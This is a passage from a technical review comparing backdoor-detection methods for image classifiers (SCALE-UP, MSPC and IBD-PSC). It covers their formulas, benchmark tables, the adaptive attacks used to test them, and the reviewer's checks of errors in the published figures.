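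| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.928 | 0.933 |

Most of SCALE-UP's lead comes from WaNet and ISSBA, where three of the other four detectors do little better than chance. On the remaining four attacks, SCALE-UP without clean images averages 0.93, while STRIP and DeepSweep both average 0.89. STRIP does slightly better than SCALE-UP on BadNets, and ShrinkPad and the frequency detector do better than it on TUAP.

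A conference reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the other detectors were designed for patch triggers. In their *Rebuttal*, Guo and colleagues answered that all four detect TUAP to some extent, even though its trigger covers the whole image. They attributed the failures on WaNet and ISSBA to triggers that change from image to image.

On Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP's average AUROC was 0.905 without clean images and 0.909 with them. The next best detector, DeepSweep, averaged 0.799. Guo and colleagues write that SCALE-UP beat every other detector by 0.5 on WaNet, but their figures give a lead of 0.44 (0.946 against 0.503 for the next best).

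Readers should treat all such comparisons with care. STRIP's AUROC for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is 0.989 here but was only 0.790 in Liu and colleagues' tests of TeCo. The network, the trigger and other settings differed, and a detector's score can depend on them as much as on the attack.

#### What the clean images add

On CIFAR-10, using 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC by only 0.005, so a defender gains little by collecting and labelling them. This may be because the model in an all-to-one attack assigns every successful triggered image to the same target class. The correction then shifts all their scores in the same way, and helps only if it lowers the scores of clean images from other classes relative to those in the target class.

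The difference of 0.005 may reflect a change in the models as well as the clean images. Guo and colleagues write in their appendix that they trained the backdoored models differently for the version with clean images, adding up to 5% of poisoned images that affect labels other than the target. They did this because WaNet and ISSBA can make a CIFAR-10 network unusually sensitive to noisy images, which a defender with clean data might notice.

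The correction helped more on VGG-19, an older type of convolutional network. Guo and colleagues added this test at a reviewer's request because they had used only ResNets. On Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.887, and the AUROC for ISSBA rose from 0.767 to 0.836. In a separate test with ResNet-34, results improved with more clean images and were best with 100 or more per class.

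#### Brightness compared with noise

To find out whether any disturbance would do, Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening with random noise of increasing strength and left the rest of the test unchanged. The table sets this variant beside the ordinary method, all without clean images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | CIFAR-10, noise instead of scaling |
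|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.816 |
| Physical | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.858 | 0.698 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.497 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.421 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.724 |

Adding random noise works about as well as brightening for detecting visible patches but fails against WaNet and ISSBA. Guo and colleagues suspect that the features of an invisible trigger spread over the whole image are less robust, though they have no theory for it. Part of the reason may be that multiplying an image by 3 also triples a faint pattern hidden in its darker areas, whereas random noise can mask the pattern.

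The results also depend on the network. Switching from ResNet to VGG-19 on Tiny ImageNet lowers the AUROC for ISSBA from 0.948 to 0.767 but raises it for TUAP from 0.763 to 0.858. Guo and colleagues left vision transformers, a newer type of network, for future work.

#### Larger triggers, more triggers and more targets

SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.93 as Guo and colleagues enlarged the patch in BadNets and the physical attack on Tiny ImageNet. It also stayed high when they used several different triggers for one target label. When they gave every CIFAR-10 class its own BadNets backdoor, the AUROC was at least 0.883.

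Guo and colleagues also tested a source-specific trigger, a kind that STRIP had already failed to detect reliably. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.617, while SCALE-UP's was 0.971, the same to three decimals as for ordinary BadNets. It is plausible that SCALE-UP would still work, since brightening an image adds no content from other classes. But scaling by a factor of 11 also wipes out much of the source object, which the trigger depends on, so it is surprising that the result doesn't change at all.

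#### Time and queries

SCALE-UP slowed prediction by about 5% on one graphics card, and ShrinkPad was the only other detector that was faster. A reviewer asked how this was possible when the model has to classify several more images. In the *Rebuttal*, Guo and colleagues explained that they send all the copies through the model as one batch, which a graphics card processes almost as fast as a single image. They timed STRIP and ShrinkPad the same way.

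The 5% figure therefore applies to someone who runs the model, or to a service that accepts batches and has spare capacity. For a customer who pays for each prediction, six queries cost six times as much as one. Guo and colleagues note that a defender who can get only one prediction at a time could run several in parallel, using more memory.

### Weak triggers and attackers who know the test

An attacker can try to evade detection by poisoning fewer images, which weakens the link the model learns between the trigger and the target label. Guo and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10, down to a poisoning rate of 0.4%, or 200 images. At that rate, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP's AUROC was still above 0.95 for triggered images that received the target label, and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

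The higher figure is more useful to a defender. When the trigger fails and the model gives the correct label, the image does no harm, and its prediction should respond to brightening as a clean image's would. The test works even at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, where clean images outnumber poisoned ones 249 to 1. With numbers this unequal, the balance of votes on which the theorem's proof depends does not explain why the label stays steady in these networks.

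Guo and colleagues built an attack to evade the test by training the model not to give the target label to brightened triggered images. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, this cut the test's AUROC to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing.

Guo and colleagues reply that the new backdoor is fragile. Random noise with a magnitude below 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, greatly reduced the attack's success rate but had little effect on ordinary BadNets. They suspect that the extra training goal keeps the model from generalising well from the poisoned images. A defender could stop the attack without detecting it by adding noise to every incoming image.

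Guo and colleagues tested this reply against only one attack on one dataset. It also requires running a second defence alongside SCALE-UP, since the customer can't know in advance which kind of backdoor the model has. They measured how the noise affects the attacks but not how many clean images the model then misclassifies, and a network trained on clear pictures may lose accuracy with noise that strong. They didn't test an attacker who expects the noise as well.

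### Admitted limits

SCALE-UP can't reconstruct the trigger. One reviewer saw this as its main weakness, because a user can't find out before deployment whether the model has a backdoor. The reviewer added that losing about 2% of camera frames to false alarms would be unacceptable in a self-driving car.

In the *Rebuttal*, Guo and colleagues conceded that the method doesn't recover triggers but argued that it can still help before deployment. If the defender has the training data, they can run SCALE-UP on it, and a large number of flagged images would suggest a backdoor. Guo and colleagues responded to concerns about false alarms by saying that users can adjust the threshold to suit their needs. Hou and colleagues later measured how many clean images the test flags in practice.

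*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) adapts SCALE-UP to test whole models and uses it as one of its baselines. With no triggered images to score, it combines the scores from a set of test images into one verdict per model.

Guo and colleagues expect the detector to fail in two situations. The first is when the model hasn't overfitted its trigger. They warn that detection may get sharply worse when the attack success rate is low. Their test with few poisoned images shows a milder decline, but it covers only BadNets, whose patch is easy to learn.

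The second is a simple task. They found that SCALE-UP may fail on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), though they give no figures. They suggest that the images in such datasets vary so little that the network overfits the clean ones too. Clean predictions then stay as steady as triggered ones, so the SPC doesn't separate the two. By the same reasoning, Tiny ImageNet would be a favourable test, because the backdoored models there had a clean accuracy as low as 37%, and such uncertain predictions should change easily.

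SCALE-UP's failures on MNIST may have a more direct cause. The digits are mostly white strokes on a black background. Black pixels stay at 0 whatever the factor and white ones stay at 1, so brightening changes little except the grey edges of the strokes. The model receives nearly the same picture six times and gives it the same label. This can't explain the failures on GTSRB, which consists of colour photographs. Among the label-only tests, TeCo is the better choice for GTSRB, where it did well against all-to-one attacks.

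## Cleaning training data with a masked scaling test (MSPC)

Guo and colleagues suggested that someone who has collected training images from strangers can apply the scaling test to the training set. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method called mask-aware scaled prediction consistency (MSPC), which tries to find the individual poisoned images so that the owner can delete them and retrain.

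The owner first trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect set. If the set contains poisoned images, the classifier learns the backdoor, and the owner can study how the classifier reacts to altered training images. MSPC also needs the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would alter the output, so query access isn't enough.

Pal and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither clean images nor a hand-set threshold. Clean images can be impossible to get. Their example is autism research that relies on home videos uploaded by parents, where nobody can supervise the recording. A good threshold depends on the attack, the dataset and the poisoning rate, and the owner of a suspect dataset rarely knows the attack or the poisoning rate.

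### Where plain scaling misleads

Pal and colleagues first computed the SPC of images in poisoned training sets. An image's SPC is the share of its brightened copies that keep the original label, and they used 11 copies, brightened by factors of 2 to 12. For BadNets, poisoned images scored higher than clean ones on average, but scores varied widely within both groups. For Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, the two groups had almost the same scores.

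Some poisoned images score low because brightening destroys the trigger. In one example from Pal and colleagues, the model assigns an ImageNet picture with a BadNets patch to the target class, class 1, at its original brightness, but to class 71 at 5, 7, 9 and 11 times that brightness. Clipping can turn the trigger's pixels white, or whiten the background so that the trigger no longer stands out. The Blend pattern on a CIFAR-10 image had almost disappeared at 7 times the original brightness.

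Clean images can also score high, most often because they contain a dark object, which keeps its shape when the picture gets brighter. One clean ImageNet picture kept its label, class 3, at all four of those factors.

Less commonly, an image turns completely white and the model happens to give white images the same label as the original, as with an aeroplane in CIFAR-10. In another case, a picture of a cat kept its label when scaled by a factor of up to 9, although the cat had vanished and only a yellow patch was left. When Pal and colleagues pasted this patch onto a black image, the model still predicted "cat". Pasting it onto pictures of other objects did not have this effect, so the patch was much weaker than a backdoor trigger.

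### The masked score

MSPC changes each image before brightening it. It subtracts a small constant $\tau$ from every pixel and multiplies the result by a mask $m$, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each position in the image:

$$x^m=(x-\tau)\odot m$$

The score then compares the model's label for the original image with its labels for the brightened, masked copies:

$$\ell_{MSPC}(x,m,\tau)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\phi_n(x),\qquad \phi_n(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C(n\cdot x^m)=C(x)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

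As before, $C$ is the predicted label and $S$ is the set of factors. If 8 of the 11 copies keep the label, the score is (8 − 3)/11 = 0.45. If only 5 do, it is −0.09. MSPC flags an image when its score is above zero, meaning most copies kept the label. The score can't be zero because the number of factors is odd.

The mask should keep the part of the image that contains the trigger and remove the rest. In a poisoned image, this removes the background that would otherwise turn white and hide the trigger. In a clean image, it removes the object, so the label should change even if the object would have stayed recognizable when brightened. The shift $\tau$, which Pal and colleagues set to 0.1, keeps some trigger pixels from reaching the upper limit of 1.

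Mask values between 0 and 1 also dim the image. The table shows two neighbouring trigger pixels at a factor of 5:

| Original value | Brightened only | Shifted by 0.1, then brightened | Shifted, masked with 0.2, then brightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.25) | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 (clipped from 4.00) | 1.00 (clipped from 3.50) | 0.70 |

Plain brightening makes the two pixels identical, which erases the pattern. The shift saves only the darker pixel, while the mask restores most of the original contrast.

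### Finding the mask and sorting the images

The owner doesn't know where the trigger is, so MSPC has to find the mask and the poisoned images together. Each task would be easy if the other were done. Pal and colleagues write this as a bi-level optimisation problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. They took the idea from Meta-SIFT, a 2022 method for selecting a clean subset of a poisoned dataset.

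Each training image $x_i$ has a marker $w_i$, which is 1 if the method currently considers the image poisoned and 0 if not. The inner problem finds the best mask for the marked images:

$$m^*(w)=\arg\min_m\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}D_{KL}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

$F$ gives the model's probabilities for all classes, and $N$ is the number of training images. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. It replaces the score in this step because labels change in jumps and gradient descent needs a smooth quantity. The last term penalises large masks by adding up the mask's values. Without it, a mask that dimmed the whole picture evenly could undo much of the brightening for clean images as well.

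The outer problem sorts the images:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-w_i)\,\ell_{MSPC}(x_i,m^*(w),\tau)$$

Only unmarked images count towards this sum. Marking every image with a positive score and no others makes it as small as possible if the mask stays fixed. In practice, the method alternates between the two problems:

1. Set every value of the mask to 1.
2. Score all training images and mark those with a score above zero.
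3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent so that the marked images keep their predictions when brightened.
4. Return to step 2 with the new mask.

Pal and colleagues ran four rounds, with ten passes of gradient descent per round on CIFAR-10 and five on the larger datasets. They describe the alternation as a compromise because it does not account for how the best mask would change with the markers.

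MSPC fixes its threshold at zero, so the owner doesn't have to choose one. With a full mask and no shift, a score above zero is the same as an SPC above 0.5, so the first round is nearly the plain scaling test with that cut-off. This is a poor start for some attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Blend images among 50,000, plain SPC at 0.5 catches about 635 of the Blend images and also flags about 8,200 clean ones. Only 7% of the flagged images are poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole set. After the last round, however, MSPC catches 99.9% of the poisoned images.

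One likely reason is that all images share a single mask. The clean images in the marked group have little in common, so no small mask can preserve all their predictions. The poisoned images all contain the same pattern, so even a few of them can shift the mask towards it. Pal and colleagues don't prove this must happen, and a group with too few poisoned images could produce the wrong mask.

### Detection results

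Pal and colleagues tested MSPC with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 10% in the main tests. The attacks included Trojan, DFST and Adaptive-Blend. Trojan uses a pattern computed from a network's last layer. DFST changes the style of the whole image, in this case to look like a sunrise scene. Adaptive-Blend, which had a poisoning rate of 0.3%, hides its poisoned images by using only half of the trigger's 16 pieces during training and leaving half of those images with their correct labels.

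They compared MSPC with plain SPC, STRIP and two detectors designed for training data. ABL looks for images with an unusually low training loss, and SD-FCT for images whose internal features change when the picture is rotated or distorted. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | MSPC | SPC | STRIP | ABL | SD-FCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.951 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
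| Blend | 0.953 | 0.503 | 0.996 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| Label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.925 | 0.989 | 0.697 | 0.542 |
| TUAP | 0.928 | 0.813 | 0.986 | 0.772 | 0.692 |
| Trojan | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.995 | 0.907 | 0.861 |
| WaNet | 0.933 | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.412 |
| DFST | 0.575 | 0.352 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.886 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.905 | 0.331 | 0.138 | 0.452 | 0.423 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.656 | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.721 |

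MSPC has the best average because every other detector does worse than chance on Adaptive-Blend. On the other seven attacks, STRIP averages 0.947 and MSPC 0.893. An owner who has 100 clean images to blend with may therefore do better with STRIP, unless the attacker has tried to hide the poisoned images. On the larger datasets, both methods score above 0.98 in every test except BadNets on ImageNet200, where MSPC scores 0.998 and STRIP 0.868.

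MSPC improved on plain SPC in all these tests. It also did so on a small vision transformer, though only with BadNets. In that case, MSPC's AUROC was at least 0.980 on all three datasets, while SPC's was at most 0.917.

### Retraining on what is left

The next table shows the results at MSPC's built-in threshold, with plain SPC at 0.5 for comparison, and what happened when Pal and colleagues retrained the model without the images that MSPC had flagged:

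| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images caught by SPC | Poisoned images caught by MSPC | Clean images flagged by MSPC | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 56.9% | 100% | 15.6% | 88.4%, 81.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 12.7% | 99.9% | 10.4% | 88.3%, 79.3% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 93.7% | 99.6% | 14.3% | 89.4%, 83.1% | 2.6% |
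| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 55.8% | 100% | 10.2% | 88.6%, 79.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 43.9% | 87.9% | 11.3% | 88.2%, 79.4% | 32.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 95.5% | 100% | 0.6% | 53.0%, 54.1% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 31.5% | 97.9% | 0.6% | 53.2%, 53.6% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet200, BadNets | 99.3% | 100% | 0.6% | 62.4%, 62.4% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet200, Blend | 35.0% | 93.5% | 0.3% | 62.0%, 62.6% | 89.3% |

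Before retraining, every attack had an ASR of at least 98.5%. Pal and colleagues write that retraining lowers it to 0.52% or less for most attacks, but their figures show this in only four of the nine cases.

A detector can catch nearly all the poisoned images and still leave the backdoor in place. On ImageNet200, MSPC missed 6.5% of the Blend images, about 0.65% of the original training set, and the attack still succeeded 89% of the time. The WaNet result averages three very different runs, and its standard deviation of 46.6 points fits one run in which the attack success rate stayed near 99% and two in which it fell to about zero. Pal and colleagues say they don't specifically recommend retraining and that owners can decide what to do with the flagged images.

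MSPC wrongly flags at least 10% of clean images on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.5% on the datasets with 200 classes. A single class makes up 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in those datasets, so MSPC may be flagging most of the clean images in the target class. If the mask leaves little visible except the trigger's position, the model may tend to predict the target label, which counts as a consistent prediction for an image that already had this label. In one example, a masked and brightened image of a cat did receive the target label. But the model's prediction for a clean ImageNet image from the target class changed, as it should, so the problem doesn't affect every such image.

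The other CIFAR-10 figures also fit this explanation. A model retrained without one of the ten classes should lose about 9 points of accuracy, and three of the five retrained models did. A model with no training images left for the target label would also stop predicting that label, so its ASR would fall to zero, but that would not show that the other classes are safe. An owner should check which labels the flagged images have before deleting them.

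### Patches, warps and changes of style

A single mask seems best suited to a trigger that stays in one place. In Pal and colleagues' pictures of BadNets images, the mask settles on the patch. A warp moves pixels all over the image, so there is no single region for the mask to keep, though Pal and colleagues suggest that it still finds the most effective part of the warp.

The results don't show a clear weakness against warping. MSPC caught fewer WaNet images than BadNets images on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but it caught 99.9% of WaNet images at a rate of 5% and all of them on Tiny ImageNet. At the 5% rate, it caught fewer Blend images (83.1%) and TUAP images (85.9%).

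This version of WaNet may be easier to detect than the original. Pal and colleagues consider attackers who can poison data but not control training, so they left out Nguyen and Tran's special training procedure, which the original needed to evade Neural Cleanse.

MSPC fails most clearly on DFST, with an AUROC of 0.575. DFST's sunrise style changes the colours of the whole picture depending on its content, but a mask can only dim or hide pixels. Brightening also alters the colours that make up the trigger. Pal and colleagues note this possible limitation and recommend further research on such attacks.

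### An attacker who knows the mask

Pal and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the optimised mask for a poisoned model. The attacker adjusts a BadNets-like trigger so that the model's predictions change as much as possible when masked images get brighter. On that model, the average score of triggered images fell from 0.99 to −0.72, slightly below the −0.68 of clean images, and the attack still succeeded every time.

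The attacker then used the new trigger to poison 10% of a training set. The owner trained a new model on this set and computed a new mask, and MSPC detected the poisoned images with an average AUROC of 0.955. The reported standard deviation of 0.333 over three runs must be a mistake, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and so can't vary that much around such a high average. Pal and colleagues suggest that MSPC may have succeeded because several different masks work equally well, or because the trigger's resistance doesn't carry over to a newly trained model.

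The test covers one patch attack, whose trigger the attacker tuned to a model the owner never used. A simpler attack might be harder to stop. An attacker who controls only the training data could add brightened triggered images with their correct labels to try to imitate the attack that evaded SCALE-UP.

### Later tests by other researchers

Hou and colleagues tested MSPC on training sets poisoned by three attacks. Its AUROC was 0.980 and 0.986 on two of the attacks but only 0.747 on the third, where it caught 55% of the poisoned images and flagged 19% of the clean ones.

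Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used MSPC as one of 12 baselines for their own detector. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, first with classes of equal size and then with nine of the ten classes reduced. The attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. These are the averages over the ten attacks:

| Largest class relative to the others | MSPC: poisoned caught | MSPC: clean flagged | SCALE-UP: poisoned caught | SCALE-UP: clean flagged |
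|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 86% | 19% | 79% | 21% |
| 2 times | 77% | 28% | 74% | 33% |
| 100 times | 31% | 10% | 53% | 29% |
| 200 times | 17% | 8% | 25% | 25% |

With equal classes, the mask improves on SCALE-UP by less than it did in Pal and colleagues' tests. MSPC did best on WaNet, catching 95% of the poisoned images and flagging 8% of the clean ones, which is further evidence that it isn't especially weak against warping. It did worst on Trojan, where it caught 67%, compared with 100% in the original tests.

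MSPC misses most poisoned images when one class is 100 times as large as the others. This may be because the first round marks too few poisoned images for the mask to find the trigger. That is more plausible than the explanation from Lin and colleagues, who blame an optimisation step that raises the cross-entropy loss of poisoned images. Their description fits Meta-SIFT, but MSPC has no such step. Datasets of medical images or rare faults often have very uneven class sizes, so their owners can't rely on MSPC's results from balanced datasets.

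MSPC's false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is also high by recent standards. *SCR* (2026) presents a detector that compares images with a clean reference. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it caught 98.2% of BadNets images and flagged 1.0% of clean ones.

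## Detecting triggers by scaling model parameters (IBD-PSC)

IBD-PSC (input-level backdoor detection via parameter-oriented scaling consistency) looks for triggers by enlarging the model's parameters instead of brightening the image. The defender makes several copies of the network altered in this way and measures their confidence in the label that the original network gave. This confidence usually drops for an ordinary image but tends to persist for a triggered one. Hou and colleagues presented the method at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

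IBD-PSC requires white-box access, so it can't replace SCALE-UP when the defender can only query the model through a prediction service. It suits someone who has downloaded a network but lacks the computing power to repair it.

### What goes wrong with pixels

Hou and colleagues start from the clipping problem in SCALE-UP. Brightening hardly changes a clean image with large black and white areas, so the image may keep its label and cause a false alarm. In a triggered image, brightening can turn bright areas white and hide a trigger such as a white square, so the test misses it. Pal and colleagues found both kinds of error in their work on MSPC.

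Yiming Li co-wrote both the SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers, so the criticism comes partly from the team behind the original method.

Black and white pixels may matter less than this argument suggests. Handwritten digits should be close to the worst case, but when Lin and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on an MNIST training set poisoned with BadNets, it caught 98.9% of the poisoned images and flagged 17.5% of the clean ones. The largest class in that set was twice the size of the others. When it was 100 times their size, SCALE-UP flagged 84.3% of the clean images, so uneven classes impaired detection more than black and white pixels alone did.

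### Enlarging the batch-normalisation layers

A model's parameters have no upper limit like that of pixels. Hou and colleagues chose those of the batch-normalisation layers, which most modern convolutional networks use to keep the numbers passing through them on a common scale. Such a layer turns an incoming value $a$ into

$$\phi(a;\gamma,\beta)=\gamma\left(\frac{a-\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\epsilon}}\right)+\beta$$

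Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the values, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. If $a = 7$, $\mu_a = 5$, $\sigma_a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the output is 1.5. Multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 raises the output to 2.25.

After training, the network normally uses a stored mean and deviation, so the next layer doesn't cancel the enlargement. In a simple chain of layers, the enlargements multiply, so ten layers with a factor of 1.5 give a total factor of roughly 58.

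Hou and colleagues first tried this on ResNet-18 networks, which have 20 batch-normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled up the parameters of the last of these layers, then the last two, and so on, and tracked the average confidence in the originally predicted label. In a model without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for clean and triggered images. In models with BadNets, WaNet or BATT backdoors, confidence fell for clean images but hardly changed for triggered ones.

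The detector has a preparation stage, which the defender runs once:

1. Multiply $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5 in the last layer, then in the last two, and so on, measuring the error on 100 clean images each time.
2. Stop when the enlarged model misclassifies more than 60% of these images. The number of enlarged layers at that point is $k$.
3. Build five models, in which the last $k$, $k+1$, $k+2$, $k+3$ and $k+4$ layers are larger.

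For each incoming image, the defender then takes the label $y'$ from the original model and averages the probability that the five enlarged models give to it. This average is the parameter-oriented scaling consistency (PSC):

$$PSC(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1}\hat F_i^{\omega}(x)_{y'}$$

$\hat F_i^{\omega}$ is the model with the parameters of its last $i$ batch-normalisation layers multiplied by $\omega$. Here $\omega = 1.5$ and $n = 5$. IBD-PSC flags the image if its PSC is above 0.9.

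With $k=10$ and a target label of "truck", two pictures of frogs might score as follows:

| Image | Original label | Last 10 layers | Last 11 | Last 12 | Last 13 | Last 14 | PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | frog | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Triggered | truck | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The clean images need correct labels because the defender must count errors to find $k$. Hou and colleagues report that the method works with as few as 25 images, although its F1 against one attack did not level off until 100 images. The threshold matters little on CIFAR-10, where values from 0.5 to 0.9 can all give a high F1 against BadNets, WaNet and BATT.

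The choice of layers matters much more. Enlarging the parameters in all the layers cut the AUROC to 0.664 for Blend and to 0.224 for the label-consistent attack. Starting from the front of the network also worked poorly against these two attacks and BATT. Hou and colleagues suggest that the early layers respond to such triggers much as they do to ordinary image content, and that only later layers respond differently.

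### The theorem and the trouble with a single layer

Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about one batch-normalisation layer. According to the theorem, enlarging the layer's parameters can make its output as large as the defender likes, and once the output is large enough, the rest of the network assigns even a clean image to the target label. A clean image from another class therefore changes its label, while a triggered image keeps the target label it already has.

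The proof assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that the network picks the class whose cloud best explains the image. If one cloud is wider than the others, points far from the centre most likely belong to it. Suppose that a feature is a single number. For frogs, it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and for the target label a mean of 0 and a deviation of 2. A typical frog then moves as follows:

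| Enlargement | Feature | Density for frog | Density for target label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.399 | 0.121 | frog |
| 1.5 times | 3 | 0.242 | 0.065 | frog |
| 3 times | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | target label |

The proof also has to show that the target label has the largest feature variance. Hou and colleagues argue that the backdoor causes this. They treat the trigger as a small shift in the features that must make the model assign any image to the target label. They write this requirement as an inequality that must hold at every point of the feature space, which is possible only if the target label has the largest variance. But real images fill only part of that space, and a backdoor can work on all of them without satisfying the inequality elsewhere, so the conclusion about the variance doesn't strictly follow.

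Their own experiments show the theorem failing in places. They enlarged one layer at a time and counted how many clean CIFAR-10 images received the target label. Adap-Patch in the table is an attack designed to slip past existing defences:

| Attack | First layer, 5 times | First layer, 100,000 times | 15th layer, 5 times | 15th layer, 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.8% | 100% | 11.4% | 29.0% |
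| WaNet | 10.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| BATT | 62.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0% | 0.4% | 76.8% | 96.5% |

By the theorem, every share should approach 100% as the factor grows. For Adap-Patch in the first layer and BadNets in the 15th, the share barely changed between factors of 1,000 and 100,000, so even larger factors would probably not help. A defender also can't know in advance which layer suits an unknown attack. Hou and colleagues therefore scale several layers by a small factor, which they found more stable.

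The theorem doesn't fully explain the method either. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests, enlarging the parameters made the model less confident about clean images from the target class and shifted its predictions towards one of the harder classes, such as "cat". If it had pushed all images towards the target label, these clean images would have kept their label and looked triggered. The shift therefore helps the detector, but Hou and colleagues call it unexpected and leave the reason to future work.

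### A retest of four detectors

Hou and colleagues compared IBD-PSC with STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used ResNet-18 networks with a poisoning rate of 10%, ran the older detectors with their default settings, and chose the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean images. These are the AUROC values on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
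|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Physical | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Input-aware | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| BATT | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |

The paper gives SCALE-UP an average AUROC of 0.731 on CIFAR-10, but the seven values above average 0.874. Adding the six further attacks that Hou and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 gives 0.825, so the printed figure doesn't match that set either and is probably a mistake. Several other printed averages are slightly off. The next table uses averages recalculated from the seven individual results on each dataset, with the lowest result in brackets:

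| Dataset | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.645 (0.364) | 0.867 (0.675) | 0.874 (0.644) | 0.991 (0.972) |
| GTSRB | 0.655 (0.356) | 0.905 (0.829) | 0.726 (0.309) | 0.965 (0.940) |
| ImageNet subset | 0.667 (0.528) | 0.904 (0.690) | 0.747 (0.322) | 0.990 (0.967) |

IBD-PSC has the highest AUROC in all 21 tests. Among the detectors that need only labels, SCALE-UP and TeCo are about equal on CIFAR-10, but TeCo is far ahead on the other two datasets. Guo and colleagues had warned that SCALE-UP might fail on GTSRB. In these tests, it fails there on some attacks, such as WaNet (AUROC 0.309), but not on others, such as BadNets (0.913).

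STRIP and SCALE-UP have exactly the same AUROC (0.563) and F1 (0.356) for WaNet on the ImageNet subset, which looks like a copying error.

IBD-PSC was also tested against six further attacks on CIFAR-10. Three were the label-consistent attack, Adap-Patch and the source-specific TaCT. The other three were NARCISSUS, which leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct, BPP, which reduces the number of colours in an image, and SRA, which replaces a narrow part of a trained network. IBD-PSC's AUROC ranged from 0.939 to 0.999 across the six attacks. TeCo did slightly better than IBD-PSC on TaCT and BPP.

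SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.614 on TaCT, although Guo and colleagues had reported 0.971 for a source-specific trigger. TaCT also trains the model to ignore the trigger on images from other classes, which may explain why the backdoor weakens when the image is brightened until the source object disappears.

Other results also differ from those in earlier papers. When Liu and colleagues tested TeCo, they reported an AUROC of 0.283 for STRIP against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, while the IBD-PSC paper reports 0.962. TeCo's result for Blend drops from 0.935 to 0.675. In each case, the researchers running the comparison had designed a new detector, and theirs came out ahead. IBD-PSC's lead over SCALE-UP on Blend and WaNet is too large to dismiss for this reason, but a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence that one detector is better.

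#### Time and memory

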